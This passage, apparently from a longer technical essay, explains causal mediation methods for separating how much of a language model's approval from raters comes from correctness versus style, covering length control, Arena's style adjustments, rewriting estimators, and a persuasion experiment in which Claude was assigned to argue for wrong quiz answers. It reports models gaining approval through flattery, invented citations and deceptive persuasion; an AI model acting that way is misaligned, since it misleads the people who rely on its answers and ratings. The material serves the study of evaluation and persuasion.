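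The best remedy is to create the missing combinations, for instance by generating pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. Another is to ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up the larger of two boxes. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, a reward model can predict the choices perfectly from colour alone. Training the model to base its scores on the stated reason, such as the size of the box, raised its accuracy by up to 1.5 times when colours changed. Asking for reasons is less promising for flattery and layout, since raters can only report influences they have noticed. It is also disputed whether positivity holds for the best-known method of correcting ratings for answer length.

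### Independence across two worlds

The natural direct effect combines the new presentation with the old model's correctness. To estimate it with the mediation formula, the developer must assume

Y(new, m) ⊥ M(old).

Whether the old model would get a question right must be unrelated to how the rater would judge an answer in the new presentation. The natural indirect effect needs the same condition with the models swapped. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls this *cross-world* condition the most controversial assumption because it concerns events under incompatible treatments. A patient cannot both have and not have an operation, so in medicine no experiment can enforce or refute the condition.

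The cross-world independence assumption can fail even when the treatment does not affect any common cause of mediator and outcome, though researchers often treat that as sufficient. Andrews and Didelez (2020) show this with an example in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*. A gene slows the walking of people with natural knees and worsens scarring after knee surgery. Surgery removes the gene's effect on walking, and without surgery there is no scar. The gene therefore does not affect both walking speed and quality of life by separate routes in either group, but it still links how fast a person would walk without surgery to what her quality of life would be after it.

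Technical questions could cause a similar problem. Suppose half of all questions are technical, and the old model is less accurate on those than on the rest, while the new model is equally accurate on both. The new model uses jargon so fluently that raters cannot tell its right technical answers from its wrong ones. In the old presentation, raters approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones for both kinds of question.

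| Question | Old model right | New model right | Approval of right answers, new presentation | Approval of wrong answers, new presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 20% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Plain | 80% | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **60%** | **90%** | **70%** |

The averages match the running example, so the mediation formula again predicts that raters would approve 80% of answers with the new presentation and the old accuracy. The true figure is 86%, the average of 90% for technical questions and 82% for plain ones. Presentation alone therefore raises approval by 26 points instead of 20. Given the new presentation, the change in accuracy lowers approval by four points instead of raising it by two, because the new model gained accuracy where raters could not see it and lost some where they could. There is no confounding within either model's answers.

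Andrews and Didelez simulated their knee example with 327,680 combinations of settings. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error in the direct effect stayed within four percentage points at settings they considered plausible, though in one case the error was nearly 70% of the true effect. At deliberately implausible settings, the error reached 18 points.

### Running both models on one question

Robins and Greenland said that checking the cross-world condition would require a crossover trial without carry-over. Researchers would observe a person under treatment, restore everything to its earlier state, and then observe the same person without treatment. A developer who puts every question to both models, as suggested earlier, comes close to such a trial by observing both M(old) and M(new).

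This lets the developer partly test cross-world independence by taking the new model's wrong answers and comparing the approval rate on questions the old model got right with the rate on those it got wrong. Independence would normally make the two rates equal. In the example with technical questions, they would be 58% and 82% if the models' successes were otherwise unrelated, so the developer would know not to trust the formula.

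It also reduces how much the developer has to assume. Suppose that, in the running example, both models are right on 45 of every 100 questions, only the new one on 15, only the old one on 5, and neither on 35. The two models are then equally correct on 80 questions. For those questions, an answer with the new presentation and the old correctness is equivalent, for this purpose, to the answer the new model actually gave, which raters have already judged.

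Only the other 20 questions need guesswork. If approval rates are the same in every group, raters approve the new model's answers to 13.5 of the 15 questions that only it got right, and to 3.5 of the five that only the old model got right. Nobody knows how they would have judged those 20 answers with correctness reversed. Restoring the old accuracy could therefore change the new model's approval by anywhere from −17 points, if raters rejected all 20, to +3 points, if they approved all 20. This range does not assume cross-world independence or the absence of confounding between correctness and approval. The developer could narrow it by reversing the correctness of those 20 answers and showing the edited versions to fresh raters.

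Even with this comparison, the edited answers must be well defined for consistency to hold, and the measure of correctness is no more accurate. The earlier cautions about answers that vary between attempts and raters who cannot unread an answer still apply.

### Carry-over between ratings

*No carry-over* means that a rater's verdict on an answer does not depend on the answers she saw earlier. *Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2011) describes a *crossover design* that relies on this assumption. Each person first takes part in an ordinary experiment. Researchers then switch the treatment but hold the mediator at its first-round value. If the first round does not affect the second, this reveals the mediated effect for each individual. For ratings, the rater would judge the new model's answer and then an equally correct answer to the same question, presented the old way. But by then she would know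 the solution, or think she did, which could affect her second verdict.

Many studies randomise the order of conditions and expect carry-over to cancel out. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) describes this expectation as often too optimistic. Carry-over cancels only if it is the same size in both directions. Suppose a polished new answer makes the next old answer look worse, so that approval of old answers falls from 60% to 50% when they come second, while approval of new answers is 82% in either order. With half the raters in each order, old answers average 55%, and the approval gain appears to be 27 points. If each rater saw only one answer, the gain would be 22 points.

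Using only each rater's first verdict avoids the problem but requires more raters. Comparing first verdicts with later ones shows whether the precaution was necessary. It may often be, since people in one persuasion experiment complied less with a model as the questions went on.

Carry-over can also come from other work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who review distressing content may bring the strain to their next task and prefer different answers as a result. A large dataset would average out these effects if raters' states varied randomly around a normal one, but not if most raters worked under the same strain. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no measured effect. Random assignment would still keep a comparison of two models valid under shared strain, but the result might not apply to rested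 raters, who may check answers more carefully.

### Errors in measuring quality

All of these calculations assume that the developer's record of which answers are right is accurate. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* warns that errors in this record can bias estimates of both direct and indirect effects.

Suppose an automatic check misjudges one answer in ten, whether the answer is right or wrong. The old model still appears to be right 50% of the time, but the new one appears to be right only 58% of the time. Some of the old answers marked right are actually wrong, so approval in that group falls from 80% to 76%, and approval of those marked wrong rises from 40% to 44%. The effect of accuracy alone then comes out as

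(0.76 − 0.44) × (0.58 − 0.50) = 0.026,

or 2.6 points instead of four. The effect of presentation alone rises slightly, from 20 points to 20.7. Purely random errors thus make a model's gain look less legitimate than it was.

Errors that depend on presentation can instead exaggerate the gain in accuracy. If the check is an AI judge that a confident tone also impresses, it will mark some of the new model's confident mistakes as right. A developer can detect both kinds of error by rechecking a random sample from each model against a slower, more reliable standard, and can correct for the error rates once they are known. If the check is wrong one time in ten, true accuracy is (apparent accuracy − 0.10)/0.80, which corrects an apparent 58% to 60%.

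### How far a hidden feature could move the share

No test can rule out every unmeasured common cause of correctness and approval. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong such a cause would have to be to change the conclusion. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) describes this analysis as crucial because even randomisation cannot guarantee that the assumptions about the mediator hold.

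The method of Imai and colleagues uses two linear regressions, one predicting the mediator from the treatment and the other predicting the outcome from both. A hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome would make the variation left unexplained by one regression correlate with that left unexplained by the other. The analyst therefore tries different values of this correlation, ρ, and recalculates the indirect effect each time. In the news experiment, the story on public order lowered tolerance by an estimated 0.51 points on the seven-point scale through students' attitudes. This estimate would fall to zero only if ρ were −0.68, although its confidence interval already includes zero at about −0.49. Political ideology is unlikely to produce a negative correlation, since conservative students were expected to score higher on both measures, so it probably does not explain the direction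 of the effect.

The method does not cover common causes that the treatment affects, such as whether a confident tone stops a rater from checking. Imai and colleagues also prove that without a restriction on ρ, the linear model is compatible with an indirect effect of any size.

When correctness and approval are both yes-or-no variables, a simpler calculation shows how much a hidden yes-or-no factor could bias the estimate. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* uses the standard formula for this bias, B = γλ, where γ is how much the factor changes the outcome and λ is how much more common the factor is in one comparison group than in the other.

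In the running example, suppose the hidden factor is whether the rater is a novice. Half of the raters are novices, and all raters write their own questions. The old model is right on 70% of novices' questions and 30% of experts', which gives the usual 50% overall. Novices therefore receive 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so λ is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If novices approve right and wrong answers alike 25 percentage points more often than experts do, the bias is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. Raters approved right answers 40 points more often than wrong ones, but only 30 of those points came from correctness. The ten-point rise in accuracy therefore raised approval by three points instead of four.

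| Novices' approval compared with experts' | Approval added by making an answer right | Effect of better accuracy alone | Share of the 22-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points lower | 50 points | 5 points | 23% |
| Equal | 40 points | 4 points | 18% |
| 25 points higher | 30 points | 3 points | 14% |
| 50 points higher | 20 points | 2 points | 9% |

All four rows fit the same ratings of the old model. The effect would fall to zero only if novices approved everything and experts approved nothing, so expertise of this kind could halve the contribution of accuracy but not eliminate it. The table assumes that expertise changes approval equally for right and wrong answers. *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* describes a fuller method for yes-or-no variables, which also allows the hidden factor's link with the mediator to differ between treatments.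 For a rating study, it would be easier to ask raters about their expertise or assign them questions at random.

### Bounds

*Bounds* are the lowest and highest values of an effect that are compatible with the data and the remaining assumptions. Unlike confidence intervals, they would not narrow with more ratings. The table gives bounds on how many points of approval better accuracy adds under the new presentation, which we estimated at two points using the mediation formula. A negative value means that the change in accuracy reduced approval. Every row assumes consistency, accurate measurement and no carry-over.

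| What the developer assumes or does | Effect of the change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of the model | −18 to 78 points |
| Also no confounding of correctness and approval | −18 to 22 points |
| Also cross-world independence | 2 points |
| Random assignment, and both models run on every question | −3 to 17 points |

The top row uses a formula by Arvid Sjölander, which *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2012) reproduces, warning that it cannot determine even the sign of an indirect effect. The second uses a formula by Robins and Richardson that drops only the cross-world assumption. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting such bounds where possible, because a wide range shows how much of a precise estimate comes from assumptions. Here the 40-point range narrows to a single number only because of a condition that the ratings alone cannot confirm.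 Without that condition, the developer can still halve the range by running both models on every question, which requires no further ratings.

Breum and colleagues found that when hidden causes may influence both mediator and outcome, separable effects, which are defined by splitting the treatment into components, have the same bounds as natural effects. Redefining the effects therefore does not help by itself, but a trial could still measure separable effects with four groups: both components old, both new, and the two mixtures. For language models, the mixtures would be hybrids like the one described earlier.

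## Holding style fixed by adjustment and by rewriting

Researchers have mostly used two methods to measure how much of a model's approval comes from its style. *Adjustment* leaves the answers as they are and corrects for style with a regression. *Rewriting* edits the answers to change one feature while keeping everything else the same. Adjustment takes less work because it can use votes that people have already cast, but rewriting can supply combinations of features that the models never produced.

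### Adjusting for length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also judges the answers, and the *win rate* is the average probability that it prefers the new model's answer. The win rate therefore measures an AI system's approval, as a cheap substitute for human approval. Dubois and colleagues showed that length could easily change the win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was only 22.9% when they told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

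Their length-controlled version of the benchmark, released in 2024, estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It starts from a regression:

P(the judge prefers the new model's answer) = σ(model + length + question).

The *model* term is the difference in general strength between the two models. The *question* term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The *length* term is φ × tanh(d), where d is the difference in length, in standard deviations, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge. Because tanh levels off, doubling an already large difference adds little. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions.

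For example, suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the question term is zero. If the new model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.61 and the predicted chance of winning is 55%. At equal length, the predicted chance is 40%.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied much less with how much detail it was told to give, ranging from 41.9% to 51.6%. Models that gave short answers rose in the ranking. One version of GPT-4 gained 20 places, while several preference-trained open models that gave long answers lost eight.

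The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for a real improvement was modest (p = 0.07). Closer agreement with human votes doesn't show that the corrected benchmark isolates quality, because Arena's voters also like long answers, and the AI judge may just have liked them even more.

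### Style and tone on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena does not tell its visitors which models they are comparing, and it converts their votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the group that then ran the site, added four features of style to this calculation: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

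σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each β is a model's score after the correction, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is that feature's effect. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. It then rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable.

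| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length matters most. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters once the regression includes length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long.

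The choice of features also affects the ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro rises, falls or stays where it was, depending on what the analyst holds equal.

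In 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* from LMArena (now called Arena) added emoji and tone to the style controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, sorted each chatbot's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The tone coefficients ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, and the emoji coefficient was about −0.004, all far smaller in magnitude than the 0.238 for length. Even so, models with an expressive style, such as Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

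The effect looks much larger in the raw votes, where, according to Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The coefficients are on a different scale, but their small size suggests that much of this advantage came from things that accompany enthusiasm, such as longer answers or stronger models. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena says this is likely because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. In those cases, the prompt is a confounder because it led to both the harsh tone and the approval.

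Both posts acknowledge that their analyses are observational. LMSYS warns that longer answers may also be better, for instance because they explain the reasoning behind a solution, and the later post says the same of positive tone. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting to address this. Both posts promised to extend the controls to every category of the leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that by October 2026 the company was also ranking models on images, web development and work as agents. Counts of headers and bold phrases would be poor measures of style in those areas.

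LMSYS describes length as a confounder, whereas Dubois and colleagues describe it as a mediator. "Mediator" is the better term for comparing models, because the choice of model changes the length of the answer. The corrected score then estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the advantage a model would have if both answers had the same style. LMSYS says the corrected score better reflects a model's "intrinsic ability", but that doesn't follow if a model's ability is part of the reason its answers are long.

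The economist Elhadi Caoui estimates from Arena's votes that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and 71% for coding. This method infers welfare from people's choices, so a user who votes for a flattering answer counts as better off. The remaining 39% doesn't measure manipulation, since people can have good reasons to value things other than intelligence.

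### Models that never write short answers

Both corrections need data on short and long answers. This requirement, called positivity, fails if a model always writes more than the baseline, because there is no data on how its shorter answers would be rated. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval does not check for this failure.

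They suspected the problem in one of their own results. They had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways and tested each version on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. One version, trained to imitate a stronger model, wrote answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, but its best gains on two editions of MixEval-Hard were only 2.5 and 5.1 points. The version that did best on MixEval-Hard gained 7.7 and 6.0 points there but only 5.1 on the length-controlled win rate. The two benchmarks measure different things, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the length correction failed, and the researchers say only that it may have.

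The regression still produces a number in such cases because it extrapolates. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, so it has little data for estimating that effect when a model's answers are all long. Arena estimates one length effect for all models. It can therefore correct the score of a model that never gives short answers, but only by assuming that length affects that model's score the same way it affects other models' scores.

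D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting each model for shorter or longer answers when the natural ones don't vary enough in length. This would supply the missing lengths, but a verbose model told to be brief may leave out different things from a naturally concise model.

### When length carries content

Another problem, which more data would not solve, is that adjusting for length can remove an entire gain in approval. Suppose raters approve 80% of long answers and 60% of short ones, whichever model wrote them. The old model gives long answers to 20% of questions and the new one to 70%, so approval rises from 64% to 74%. The two models do equally well at any given length, so the length-adjusted gain is zero.

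That result is fair if the extra length is padding. But if the new model's answers are longer because they show the user how to check the answer, then all ten points came from something useful to raters, and the adjustment removes all ten. This is *over-correction*, removing part of a model's quality along with its style. The votes and word counts are identical in both cases, so no regression on length can distinguish them.

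The correction can also make the opposite error and overrate a model, as Dubois and colleagues showed by attacking their own method. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. The regression had attributed the losses to shortness and predicted how the model would do at equal length, even though the answers were bad because most of their text was missing. A penalty on large length effects reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

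Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects win rates mainly by adding information. They propose splitting the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

*Desirability* covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

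In one test, they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. The AI judge therefore does not reward length regardless of content, although this may not hold for more skilful padding. When they asked GPT-4 for detailed answers instead, information mass and win rate both rose.

They also asked people to compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers it wrote under three different instructions. The table shows how often the answers written under those instructions won.

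| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human judges | AI judge | AI judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be relevant, logical and detailed | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The length-controlled rates are much further from the human ones than the uncorrected rates are. That gap alone doesn't show that the correction went too far, because a correction should depart from people's verdicts if people overvalue length, so Hu and colleagues are too quick to conclude that it is unreliable. The last row still gives reason for concern, because people clearly preferred answers that GPT-4 had tried to make more relevant, logical and detailed, and length control erased the whole advantage. Either length alone had swayed them or the correction discarded improvements they had reason to value.

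Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so it needs no regression. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to every instruction, the shortest under 200 words and the longest between 800 and 1,000. On these matched pairs, the AI judge's win rates were within about one point of the human ones.

They then used both benchmarks to measure the gain from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO raised the win rate of the largest TÜLU 2 model by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. For the smallest, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the gain remained after matching for length, but the difference between the benchmarks does not cleanly measure length's contribution. DPO made the answers longer, so the models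 before and after training were often compared with different reference answers.

Desirability and information mass also don't correspond to legitimate and manipulative influence. An invented study adds information mass because its details are hard to predict from the question. Hu and colleagues formally define desirability as the probability that the judge will accept the answer, so anything that wins acceptance without adding length, including flattery, counts as desirable.

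### Editing one feature at a time

Rewriting can distinguish padding from useful detail. A developer could take the long answers, delete the repetition but keep the instructions for checking the result, and show the two versions to different raters. If approval of the shortened answers stayed at 80%, the repetition had not raised it. Each pair comes close to showing how raters would have judged the same answer without one feature.

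It is hard to change only that feature. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, study experiments in which people read different texts, such as political adverts. Researchers can randomise who reads which text, but they can't randomise "negativity" or "flattery" directly, because changing either means changing the words. If the new words also alter something else that affects readers, the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Fong and Grimmer call such features *aliased*. One study they criticise compared an appeal to vote, based on ethnic identity, with an appeal to recycle, so the texts differed in far more than the ethnic appeal.

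Random assignment of texts is therefore not enough. The other features must either be unrelated to the one under study or have no effect on the reader. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments in two leading political science journals. Among the 29 survey experiments, 66% had possible aliasing and 97% used only one text per condition. A single pair of texts also limits the conclusion, because removing a compliment may matter more in a curt answer than in a warm one. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many versions of each text and measuring the other features that vary.

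Adjusting for everything else in a text is difficult because a text with a compliment has no identical text without one to compare it with. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) examines a related problem that arises when language models are used to summarise the rest of the text. Features of language are often linked, as when angry reviews contain swearing, so a detailed enough summary may show whether the feature under study is present. That leaves too few comparable texts with and without the feature.

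Fong and Grimmer also advise against adjusting for consequences of the feature being studied. If an advert sounds harsh because it attacks an opponent, the harshness is part of the attack. By the same reasoning, an analyst who wants to measure the effect of adding instructions for checking an answer should not adjust for the length those instructions add.

They warn that natural direct effects make no sense in their framework, since a fixed text cannot both have and lack a feature. This doesn't rule out such effects when comparing two models, because the treatment is then the choice of model, not the text, and an edited answer can combine one model's correctness with the other's flattery.

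### Correcting the errors of the rewriter

Language models make large-scale rewriting practical, but they tend to tidy up any text they rewrite. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, which corrects the resulting error when measuring how much a reward model responds to features such as length, sentiment or helpfulness.

They tested it on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that began with one, then asked GPT-4o to change just the opening. It also corrected the typos. In one case, the reward model scored the original review −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6, so a simple comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

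RATE rewrites the text a second time to restore the original feature. Let y⁻ be the answer after the rewriter has removed the feature, and y⁺ the answer after it has put the feature back. Instead of comparing the original with y⁻, the researchers average

R(y⁺) − R(y⁻),

where R is the reward model's score. The twice-rewritten review began with a vowel again but no longer had typing errors. It scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero, as it should be. Across the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong.

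Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions, one of which is that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature. This assumption would often fail for flattery, because adding compliments lengthens an answer and removing them shortens it.

The other assumption is that side effects add to the score without changing how much the target feature matters. The running example violates this assumption, because making a wrong answer right adds 40 points to approval under the old presentation but only 20 under the new one. If a rewriter gave every answer the new model's polish, comparing y⁺ with y⁻ would yield 20 points, even if the developer wanted the effect for the old model's answers, which is 40. Double rewriting cancels the polish's direct effect on approval, but not its effect on how much correctness matters.

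Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model whose designers had tried to remove several biases, including one towards length. It had improved less than it first appeared to and may have started penalising complex answers, which would be another over-correction.

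These results concern reward models, which can score thousands of rewrites without tiring or remembering earlier versions. The same design would work with people if each version of an answer went to a different rater, but it would need many more ratings.

### Training on rewritten pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used rewriting both to detect length bias and to remove it. They started with 50,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset, choosing only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then produced two kinds of rewrite, about 470,000 of each:

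- *Content-fixed* rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition.
- *Length-fixed* rewrites kept the length but changed the content, for example by replacing facts or removing details.

To detect bias, the researchers discarded the original preference labels and had a small reward model, based on OpenLLaMA-3B, choose between the answers in each pair. They then replaced one answer with a rewrite that kept its content but matched the other answer's length. They classified a pair as length-biased if the choice changed in more than half of these comparisons, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%).

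That figure seems at odds with Reber and colleagues' suggestion that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact. Part of the difference may come from the sample, which included only pairs where people or automated judges had preferred the longer answer. The reward models also differed. Kim and colleagues also compared rewritten answers with unedited ones, a kind of comparison that RATE is meant to correct. If adding filler to an answer made it clumsy, or shortening one removed something useful, the choice could change for reasons other than length. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that rewrites had kept their meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of the content-fixed ones.

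They then trained reward models on the rewrites. When matching the lengths had reversed a choice, they trained the models to prefer the answer that had originally lost. They also trained them to prefer original answers to equally long versions with worse content. The table compares an existing reward model before and after this training. The first four rows come from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the model picks the better of two answers. The last row uses pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter answer.

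| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Difficult chat | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Arena pairs with a shorter winner | 24.9% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that they reduced length bias without harming general performance, since the benchmark average rose slightly. The training clearly removed the preference for long answers, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell to the level of random guessing, which is 50% on every row. This looks like over-correction, or at least suggests that the model lost one cue without learning a better one.

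Other results are more favourable. On a harder version of the benchmark, accuracy on factual questions rose from 36% to 46%. The researchers also used each reward model to train a language model and had an AI judge compare its answers with Llama 2's. Retraining the reward model cut the length of the answers from 2,048 to 1,118 characters and still raised their win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%. These win rates are not adjusted for length, so such an adjustment cannot explain the improvement. A rival method that separates length from quality inside the reward model also shortened the answers, but won only 11.3% of the time.

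### Style is not manipulation

The methods hold different things fixed, so they estimate different effects.

| Method | Effect it estimates | Whose approval |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | A model's advantage if both answers were equally long | An AI judge |
| Arena's style control | A model's advantage if both answers had the same length and formatting | Arena's voters |
| AdapAlpaca | A model's advantage over a rival that writes at similar length | An AI judge, checked against people |
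| RATE | The effect of one feature, averaged over many answers | A reward model |
| Content-fixed rewriting | Whether padding or trimming an answer reverses a choice | A reward model |

A rewriting experiment measures how much a feature affects approval. To work out how much of an approval gain came through that feature, a developer also has to know how often each model uses it. Suppose the old model flatters the user in 10% of its answers and the new one in 50%, and removing the flattery lowers a flattering answer's chance of approval by 15 percentage points. If that effect is the same for all answers, the extra flattery contributed 0.40 × 15 = 6 percentage points to the gain.

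Even an accurate estimate of how much approval comes from style would not measure manipulation, because style is how a text looks and sounds, while manipulation depends on whether a feature gives the rater good reason to approve. In the earlier example of a 20-point gain, an analyst who held formatting and tone equal would remove the nine points from clearer layout and requested warmth, both of which could be legitimate. The 11 points left as "substance" would include the three from invented citations.

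Style control adjusts for features such as headers, emoji and length, so it would also miss the invented evidence and subtler reasoning errors that Wen and colleagues found. A style-controlled score could therefore rise as a model became more deceptive.

Rewriting can get closer to the distinction if raters judge the edited feature separately in right and wrong answers. In the running example, the clearer layout helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones, while the extra flattery only raised approval of wrong ones. Both features are style, so a regression that held presentation equal would remove both.

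## Persuasion experiments that measure the mediators

A rewriting experiment tests a feature that researchers chose in advance. In most persuasion experiments, models write freely, and researchers then measure features of the text and estimate how much each contributed to persuasion. Three large studies have done this with human participants, and one of them also randomized whether the persuader argued for the truth.

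### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 tried to influence the quiz takers' answers. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The quiz had ten two-answer questions. Some were trivia, some offered an invented name as the wrong answer, and some asked for short-term forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

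For each question, the experiment randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders each earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

*Compliance* means choosing the answer the persuader argued for.

| Persuader argued for | Compliance with Claude | Compliance with humans | Accuracy with Claude | Accuracy with humans |
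|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Claude's advantage in compliance was 3.48 points when it argued for the right answer, 10.31 when it argued for the wrong one, and 7.61 overall. (Compliance and accuracy do not match exactly because the researchers scored compliance on forecasts against the recent trend, and accuracy against what later happened.)

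The first two of those figures are the study's firmest causal results, because the researchers randomised both the persuader and the direction of the argument. Each figure is therefore a controlled direct effect of the persuader and does not depend on a mediation model.

It is less clear that Claude was especially good at deception. Human persuaders failed on 65% of questions when they argued for the wrong answer but only 15% when they argued for the right one, so Claude had little room to do better when it was truthful. As a share of those failures, Claude's advantage was larger when it was truthful (23%) than when it was deceptive (16%). But the truthful advantage was less robust. It shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped 12 questions that nearly everyone got right on their own.

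Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive, while human persuaders raised or lowered it by 7.8. Averaged over truthful and deceptive advice, accuracy was about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human. People gained nothing overall from following the more persuasive adviser, because it was wrong half the time.

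Claude's advantage over human persuaders also shrank. It began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each further question, which would leave roughly four points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where compliance fell by 1.58 points per question. When Claude was truthful, compliance fell by a statistically insignificant 0.45 points per question. Human persuaders showed no decline.

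Quiz takers may have learned to distrust Claude after noticing it argue for a wrong answer. Once someone had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. This gap could arise because well-informed people have such experiences more often and comply less anyway, but the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference (59.1% against 60.0%). Another possible explanation is that Claude repeated itself. An AI judge counted 5.3 repetitive phrases or sentence patterns per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for humans.

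### What carried Claude's advantage

To explain the advantage, Liu and colleagues fitted a model with five mediators. Two were the number of words the persuader wrote and how positive the wording was. The others were the frequencies of *hedges* such as "maybe", *boosters* such as "very", and *maximizers* such as "absolutely", which express an extreme degree. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans about 14. Claude also hedged less and used more maximizers.

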